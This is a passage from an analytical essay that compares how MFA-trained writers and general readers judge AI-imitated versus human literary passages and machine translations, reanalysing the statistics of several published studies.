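If two pools of raters judge the same texts and see the same quality in them, any difference between their win rates comes from taste. Researchers have compared experts and general readers this way on both literary prose and translation.

### 28 trained writers and 516 general readers

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked experts and general readers to judge the same pairs of literary passages. In each pair, a person and a model had imitated the same well-known author, working from the same prompt. The prompt contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen in the passage. The experts were 28 writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, who had also written the human passages. The general readers were 516 college graduates from Prolific.

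Three experts and 19 general readers judged each of 150 pairs for writing quality. The same numbers judged which passage came closer to the author's style, with the author's own passage beside the two imitations. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors, training it to turn a summary into the passage it summarised. They compared the new passages with the human ones in 90 further pairs, this time with 21 general readers per pair. The two rounds produced 10,920 judgements.

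Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, in this case the odds that a reader chooses the AI passage by the odds that the reader chooses the human one. Readers had to choose one of the two, so if p is the probability of choosing AI,

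odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p)/p] = (p/(1 − p))²

The odds ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so it makes preferences look stronger than they are. For writing quality with prompted models, the experts' odds ratio was 0.13. Read as ordinary odds, this would mean that experts chose AI 12% of the time, but taking the square root first gives 27%. The paper describes six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, though the votes split less than three to one.

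| Question | Readers | Prompted models: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Experts | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Writing quality | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style | Experts | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Closeness to the author's style | General readers | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

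For quality with prompted models, the two groups are 1.32 apart in log-odds, slightly more than the hypothetical gap of 1.2 in the first section. The choice of judges can therefore change which side wins a comparison. Because there were only 28 experts, their 27% could plausibly be anything from 20% to 35%, but even 35% is far below the general readers' 57%.

The experts also agreed with one another more. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

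κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When the AI passages came from prompted models, agreement on quality (kappa) was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. Given how often each group chose the AI passage, this means two experts picked the same passage in about 77% of pairs, compared with 61% expected by chance, and two general readers did so in about 55%, compared with 51%.

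A kappa of 0.08 means that general readers agreed on which pairs the AI should win only slightly more often than chance, but they may still have had a taste in common. If every reader had a 57% chance of choosing AI in every pair, kappa would be zero even though all of them leaned the same way. Either a mild liking for the models' style shared by every reader or a mix of readers with strong and opposite tastes would produce this pattern.

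### Majority verdicts and written reasons

Chakrabarty and Dhillon used the same 28 experts, along with 131 lay judges, and counted majority verdicts instead of individual votes. Experts favoured the human passage in 82.7% of pairs with prompted models. With fine-tuned models, they favoured the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs.

If three judges each independently chose the human passage 73.5% of the time, a majority would choose it in about 83% of pairs, so the 82.7% does not indicate a stronger preference than the 27% in the table.

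The paper's lay judges showed a clear preference for AI writing only after the models were fine-tuned, although the abstract states that they consistently preferred it. The fine-tuned models won 68.9% of pairs on quality and 80% on style. Prompted models won 56% on quality (84 of 150), which could plausibly be due to chance, and 47.3% on style. The larger study has many more votes and is better evidence that general readers lean slightly towards prompted AI.

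The two studies also seem to disagree about whether fine-tuning closed the gap between experts and other readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference on quality after fine-tuning (62.2% against 68.9%), while the larger study found one (58% against 70%). Chakrabarty and Dhillon had only 90 verdicts from each group, too few to reliably detect a seven-point difference.

All judges had to explain their choices. The experts wrote 126 words on average, and the lay judges wrote 79. The experts discussed the narrator's point of view, particular images and the rhythm of sentences. Two experts who read the same pair of Annie Ernaux imitations both faulted one passage for explaining too much. Lay judges cared more about clarity. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose own sentences are known for their length.

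Experts and general readers sometimes preferred the same passage. In one pair of passages imitating Marilynne Robinson, an expert and a lay judge both chose the fine-tuned model's. The expert praised the rhythm of its repeated phrases, and the lay judge praised an image of a wild berry.

### Different readers or different texts

Marco and colleagues tried to explain why earlier studies of AI fiction had reached conflicting results. They described the stories in five datasets by 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, readability, changes of mood, and how predictable the text was to a language model. For each reader, they took pairs of stories that the reader had scored differently and trained a statistical model to predict from the differences in features which one the reader had scored higher. Each reader's profile recorded how useful each feature was for these predictions. A clustering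 algorithm then sorted the profiles into two groups without any information about who the readers were.

Most of the business students and Mechanical Turk workers fell into one group. Sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary and readability best predicted their choices. Most critics and other literary professionals fell into a second group, where range of themes, rhythm, rhetorical devices and mood mattered more. Creative-writing students were split between the two groups.

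Marco and colleagues conclude that readers' priorities explain much of the conflict between studies. But each kind of reader judged different stories, and the opponents also differed between reader groups.

| Readers | Human texts | AI texts | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Short film synopses from public databases | A small fine-tuned model, BART-large | 57.6% |
| Creative-writing students | Five stories | Stories by 12 models | 23.0% |
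| Literary experts | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| Critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

Lower rows of the table have more expert readers but also more accomplished human writers. The 23% for creative-writing students is an average over 12 models of uneven quality, and the students rated GPT-4 above the human writers on most criteria.

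The profiles have the same weakness. A feature can help predict a reader's choices only if the stories differ in it, so people who read the same dataset may have similar profiles for that reason alone. Some of the reported averages for vocabulary are also negative, which the measure's formula doesn't allow, so the finding about vocabulary is doubtful. The two groups of readers may be real, but this analysis is much weaker evidence for them than the two groups' votes on identical passages.

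The BART-large result counts against overlap as a general explanation. BART-large is not a chatbot tuned on annotators' choices, yet it is the only AI writer in the table that won a majority. The human writers it competed against were also the least accomplished in the table, so the business students may have preferred BART-large's synopses simply because they were better.

Translation allows a cleaner comparison because professionals and crowdworkers have judged the same texts. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) covers entries from a 2020 machine-translation competition. Professional translators ranked paraphrased human translations above all the machine output. Crowdworkers ranked the paraphrases low and seemed to prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

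*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) cites an earlier 11-language project in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did for every language pair. A likely reason is that people without training in translation miss subtle errors. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that crowdworkers supplied about two-thirds of the judgements in a 2019 competition where some systems appeared to match or beat human translators.

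Translation systems of that period generally learned from existing translations, not from crowdworkers' choices between outputs. Experts and crowdworkers can therefore disagree even when annotators and raters don't overlap, so finding such a disagreement about fiction is not in itself evidence of overlap.

### Which group is more like the annotators?

Overlap can explain the results in fiction only if general readers share the annotators' taste more than experts do. Neither study of literary passages measured this, and the annotators for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are unknown.

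The little that is known about earlier annotators does not clearly show that the general readers resemble them more than the experts do. The experts were between 25 and 35 years old, a range that includes about half of the contractors who answered OpenAI's InstructGPT survey. Both groups of readers resembled those contractors in education but mostly not in nationality. But general readers and crowdworkers both do short online tasks for pay, and probably both lack special training in judging prose.

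Researchers could test for shared taste without finding the annotators. Chakrabarty and colleagues have released their readers' individual judgements, and some reward models are publicly available. If a reward model's scores predicted general readers' choices better than experts' choices, that would suggest that general readers are closer in taste to the annotators who trained it. The test would have to allow for the low agreement among general readers, which makes their individual choices hard for any model to predict.

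Even a large gap between the groups doesn't show which has the unusual taste. General readers may like the chatbots' style, or experts may dislike it. Experts may also favour the style of their own programmes. One of the writers told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that MFA courses push students towards a specific and rather odd way of writing, and another compared the sameness of AI prose to that of MFA prose. Equally skilled readers from outside these programmes, such as British editors, would help distinguish these possibilities.

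### Knowledge, effort and loyalty

Experts may notice more than general readers do. The style question gives a rough check on this, because readers had the author's own passage in front of them, so personal taste should have mattered less. With prompted models, the gap between experts and general readers was 0.95 in log-odds on style and 1.32 on quality. If the style question measured only skill, skill could explain most of the quality gap too.

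The experts' judgements probably also reflected their taste to some extent. Their ratings of style and quality correlated at 0.64 for prompted models, but at only 0.39 after fine-tuning. An expert who disliked a passage for sounding like a chatbot may have marked it down on both questions.

Experts may also have read more carefully, since they earned $75 for ten comparisons of quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. Careless voting pulls a result towards 50%, so it cannot explain why general readers reached 57% when experts reached 27%. It could explain why general readers split evenly on style with prompted models. But after fine-tuning, general readers chose the AI passage for style 80% of the time, which suggests that they took the task seriously and could answer when the difference was clear.

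Another possibility is that the experts recognised AI prose. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages, 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages and none of the human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the odds of an expert choosing a passage for style were lower by a factor of 6.3 at the top of Pangram's scale than at the bottom.

This mostly repeats the main result and adds little independent evidence that experts reacted to signs of AI. The detector separated prompted AI passages from human ones almost perfectly, so its score showed little more than whether a person or an AI had written the passage. Dividing 1 by 6.3 gives 0.16, the experts' odds ratio for style.

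A further analysis estimates that clichés account for about 16% of the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices, and that three measurable features of the prose, including clichés, together account for about 25%. Most of what the experts disliked in the prompted passages therefore remains unidentified.

Experts who recognised AI prose might have voted against it out of loyalty to their profession. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after the judging. Many saw AI as a threat to their income, and one said "you want to always be picking the person". Several had believed they could recognise AI writing and were shocked to learn they had chosen it.

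Loyalty to human writers can influence a blind vote only when the judge has a guess about who wrote each passage. It could explain the whole pattern of the experts' votes. They might have voted against the prompted models because they recognised them as AI, and for the fine-tuned models because they mistook them for people. A dislike of chatbot prose would also produce these votes.

Asking experts to guess the author after each choice would help separate the two explanations. If they still favoured human passages they had wrongly attributed to AI, loyalty would be a poor explanation. The literary experts who judged Patricio Pron's synopses made such guesses, so part of this test may be possible with existing data.

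### What fine-tuning on books changed

The experts' reversal is consistent with a mismatch of taste. After fine-tuning moved the chatbot's usual prose closer to a novelist's, the share of experts' quality votes that went to AI rose from 27% to 58%. The human passages stayed the same, so a preference for MFA prose can't by itself explain the reversal.

But general readers also chose the AI passages more often (70%, up from 57%). If they had favoured the prompted models because preference training had matched their taste, removing that style should have reduced the models' votes, unless the passages improved enough in other ways to compensate.

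The formula from the first section makes the alternatives clearer. Suppose fine-tuning raised the quality that both groups see by a, and reduced the amount of chatbot style by b. A group that gives that style a weight of w should then change its log-odds by

a − w·b

The general readers' log-odds rose by 0.55 and the experts' by 1.33. Subtracting the first from the second gives

(w_general − w_experts) × b = 0.78

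If the assumptions hold, experts therefore like chatbot style less than general readers do, but the result does not show that general readers like it. They could be indifferent to it (w = 0), in which case the improvement in quality would be 0.55 and the experts' dislike of the style would account for the other 0.78. If general readers like the style, the improvement in quality must have been larger than 0.55. The votes are consistent with both possibilities, but overlap can help explain general readers' preference for AI only if they like the style.

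A large improvement in quality is plausible. The fine-tuned models were trained on an author's complete works, which on average contained 583 times as much text as the prompt, while the human writers received 20 excerpts. GPT-4o also corrected grammar and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned models' passages before anyone judged them.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the prompted passages came from three models and the fine-tuned ones only from GPT-4o. This matters little for the experts, whose majority verdicts favored prompted GPT-4o in only 12% of its pairs and the fine-tuned version in 62%. Among general readers, prompted GPT-4o was already the most successful of the three models, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant change between it and its fine-tuned version. Some of the general readers' apparent shift may therefore come from the change of model. Even so,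 neither study found the drop in votes one would expect if chatbot style had been the main attraction.

Fine-tuning on books also differs from preference training because it teaches a model to imitate particular passages, and it can change vocabulary, plot detail and sentence structure all at once. Removing a chatbot's habits by fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that annotators caused them. A more direct experiment would give both groups of readers passages from the same model before and after preference training. If overlap between annotators and raters affects the results, preference training should raise the model's win rate more with general readers than with experts.

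Some evidence suggests that preference training removes a quality that experts may value. Marco and colleagues cite research in which RLHF reduced a measure of originality, based on how much of a text can be pieced together from phrases already on the web, by about 30%. But in their own analysis, a related measure, how predictable the text was to a language model, mattered about equally to experts and general readers. Lost originality might therefore make AI prose worse for both groups without explaining why they disagree.

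### Changing the pool but not the expertise

Experts differ from general readers in knowledge, pay and professional interests, so comparing the two is a poor way to isolate the effect of the pool raters come from. A better comparison would use people with similar training who differ mainly in country or recruitment platform. For example, college graduates hired through Upwork in the Philippines could judge the same 150 pairs as American graduates from Prolific.

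In the cross-country comparisons in earlier sections, the two groups didn't judge a shared set of human and AI texts. Petrova and colleagues' American and British participants held their own conversations with the models, so they read different answers. Ali and colleagues' American and German participants rated the same replies, but a model had written all of them, so the ratings can't show whether participants in either country favour AI over human writing.

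Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited general readers in both the United States and Britain. Comparing the two groups' votes would be an easy first step, though the countries may be too similar for the comparison to reveal much.

A new study could be fairly small. If one pool chose AI 57% of the time and another 50%, researchers would need roughly 800 independent votes from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The general readers in the existing study cast 2,850 votes on the quality of the prompted passages alone. If the Filipino graduates chose AI more often, researchers would still have to check whether this was related to their familiarity with American and British fiction, since people who know an author less well may miss faults in an imitation.
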